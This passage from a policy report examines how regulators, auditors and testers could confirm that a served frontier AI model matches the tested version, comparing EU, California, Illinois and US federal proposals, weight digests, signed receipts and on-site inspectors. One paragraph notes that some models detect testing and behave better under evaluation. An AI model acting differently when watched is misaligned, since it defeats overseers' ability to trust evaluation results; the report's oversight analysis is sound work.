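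How the developer provides this access determines whether an evaluator could use it to check a model's identity. The Code lets the developer choose between an API, access on its premises, hardware it supplies, or a download of the weights. A download gives the evaluator reference weights, which make tests like Token-DiFR possible. A private API gives the evaluator only answers, which may come from a different server than the ones customers use. A developer with closed weights will most likely choose an API.

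Evaluators who test a model before release should get more access. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), adequate access under the Code can include the model's activations and its scores for possible next words. An evaluator could save the scores and later compare them with the public service's scores, which can detect smaller differences than comparing text. But this requires the public service to reveal its scores too, and many don't.

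The AI Act gives the AI Office a stronger power. Under Article 92, the office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access through an API or other technical means, including the source code. Its experts could compute the digest of the weights on a production server and compare it with the tested version's digest. The office can use this power only when the developer's documents aren't enough to determine compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, so the power is better suited to investigations than to routine checks.

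### California and Illinois

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Ristea and Mavroudis describe this as a duty to disclose and justify any substantial modification. But the law, as enacted in 2025, doesn't define "substantially modified." It requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to report.

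A developer that counts only a new dangerous capability as a substantial change could round the weights to 4 bits or loosen a misuse filter without publishing a new report. Another developer might count any retraining as substantial. Readers would have to compare the two frameworks to find out what the absence of a report means.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that published one model's test results and knowingly served a more dangerous model under the same name could well break that rule. SB 53 doesn't give outsiders a technical way to discover such a swap, but it does protect employees who report one.

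MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and publish summaries. An auditor who has to confirm that a company follows its own release procedure could reasonably ask for the deployment records and check that the approved version went into production.

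What outside auditors can check depends on their access. AVERI, an auditing organisation led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, supported the Illinois bill. It argues that credible audits need deep, secure access to information that developers don't publish, and it has piloted one way to provide that access.

### The bills before Congress

Three bills to regulate frontier AI were under consideration in early December 2026, but none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The table also includes two proposals from Anthropic and its chief executive. None of these bills or proposals is known to require an identity check, so the last column gives an assessment of what each would allow.

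| Proposal | Who would test | What the government could do | Could testers check identity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards | Only if their access extends to the public service |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse approval, which a model needs before release | Yes, if the approval names a digest and somebody checks it later |
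| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Set safety standards and block a release | Yes, most directly, if they can reach the production servers |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Block a model only for a few kinds of imminent, severe harm | Only if their access extends to the public service |
| Dario Amodei's outline, November | Outside testers, and evaluators inside companies | Block risky training | Yes, on the same condition as under the SAFE AI Act |

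The need for an identity check is most obvious under the MONITOR Act. If a developer needs approval before releasing Heron-3, the regulator has to know what it has approved. An approval for "Heron-3" would still appear to apply after the developer replaced the weights, unless it identified the model by the manifest's digest.

The SAFE AI Act draft would give auditors the best chance to do the comparison themselves. Its evaluators would work inside the company and test models both before internal use and before release. Most of the checks in the earlier sections can't cover internal use, because customers can't send requests to an internal model or collect its receipts, so someone on the premises would have to do the checking.

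The draft's sponsors are still seeking advice on the text, according to one of them, Don Beyer, quoted in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). According to Hashim and colleagues, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. By then, many developers would have replaced the models they serve today.

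Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that Anthropic's October draft would let AI companies pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Evaluators could still have a reason to please a company that might hire them again. The evaluations would also be periodic, so the public would have to assume that the developer had changed nothing important between them. In November, Amodei proposed a broader scheme in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with mandatory risk assessments and evaluators inside the companies.

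States may act before Congress does. The original FRONTIER Act, described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), was meant to set uniform national rules and avoid differing state ones. But none of the three current bills would override stronger state laws, so California could require a digest in every transparency report even if a federal law didn't mention one.

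### What testers receive before a release

Most testing before release still depends on agreements between developers and testers. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that if an auditor can't tell whether the public version still matches the tested one, the auditor has to either repeat the tests on a schedule or treat the public service as untested.

Government testers often receive several versions of a model. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, systems that ranged from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. OpenAI said it had given the UK institute a version of its model that rarely refuses requests, along with the hidden reasoning of its safety monitor. This is a sensible way to look for dangers, because safeguards can hide what a model is able to do, but it also means that some results apply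 to systems that customers can't use.

Developers may also keep training a model while others test it. In 2025, the private evaluator Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it. Anthropic released a later version, and its *system card* (the safety report published with a model) said that the company had largely fixed the problem. OpenAI's system card for o1 said that the production model's scores might vary slightly depending on its final parameters, system prompt and other factors. These disclosures are useful, but readers can't check whether "largely" and "slightly" are accurate.

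Testers are also short of time. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, names Apollo Research, METR (another private evaluator) and CAISI as lacking the time and access they need for rigorous tests. If they can't finish testing the version they have, they are unlikely to spend days checking whether the released version matches it. A digest would let them check in seconds, if they could trust the developer's servers to report it correctly.

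Even if a receipt correctly showed that customers were getting the same weights, prompt and filters that auditors had tested, the model could still behave differently with them. Some models can tell when someone is testing them and may behave better as a result. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators therefore need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings.

In the United States, outsiders can't easily learn the terms of the government's testing. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared the following month. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that the framework's criteria, its evaluators and the companies it covers would be kept secret, so outsiders would have to take the government's and the companies'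 word for the results. They also couldn't tell which model version the testers received, or whether companies have to report later changes.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked the Senate in September to make independent audits mandatory, arguing that voluntary commitments cover only what companies allow. Since then, according to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Auditors may have their greatest bargaining power in the weeks before that deadline, so one who signs a contract this month could insist that the developer supply a digest of every version it tests or serves and give notice of each change.

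### Inspectors or receipts

Most of these proposals rely on people, while the scheme in the previous section relies mainly on receipts and proofs. An inspector, meaning an outside auditor who works on the developer's premises, can ask about anything. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes permanent examiners inside AI companies and compares them with the Pentagon staff who work in contractors' factories. Such an examiner might find something that no manifest has a field for, such as a message in which an engineer suggests switching off a filter on busy nights.

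Inspectors can also check what happened long before the model gave any answer, such as how the company trained it and whether managers overruled the safety team. And they can ask why something changed, which is usually what a regulator most wants to know.

But they see only a few machines at a time. Suppose a service runs on 10,000 servers, 1% of them have loaded the wrong model, and an inspector examines 20 at random. The chance of finding at least one bad server is

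$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18$$

If the developer knows the date of the visit, it can repair all 100 bad servers the day before, and the chance of finding one falls to zero. A short-lived fault could also start and end between visits.

Good inspectors are also scarce. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a rule requiring tests before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with releases. It also says that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from scratch. In Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, someone who helped set up the federal AI safety effort in 2023 writes that it needed teams working inside and alongside the companies but lacked the money and access.

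Receipts, by contrast, cover every answer, and a customer's app can check them without a security clearance or an appointment. They also give the public something to check besides an official's assurance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more generally that people shouldn't accept AI's outputs entirely on "institutional faith". But a receipt covers only what the manifest lists.

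A regulator that had to choose between inspectors and receipts should probably choose inspectors. They can investigate dangers that nobody thought to measure, and they can demand the digests and logs they need. Receipts alone can't show that anyone has examined the system properly.

Inspections and receipts work much better together than alone. An inspector can confirm that the manifest leaves out nothing important and that nobody has tampered with the machines that sign the receipts. The receipts cover the time between visits. If a new digest appears, the inspector knows when to return and what to ask about. Visits can then focus on those changes, which matters if there are few inspectors.

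Combining them could also ease the conflict over confidentiality. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out that developers want to protect their models and evaluators want to protect their unpublished tests. Running the tests inside a TEE can protect both, and an inspector who only compares digests doesn't need a copy of the weights.

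A short addition to a bill could require developers to report the digest of each system they test and each system they serve, and give inspectors the right to recompute both without notice on machines the inspectors choose. It should also define which parts of the served system a digest has to cover. Otherwise developers will decide that themselves, as they now decide what counts as a substantial modification in California.
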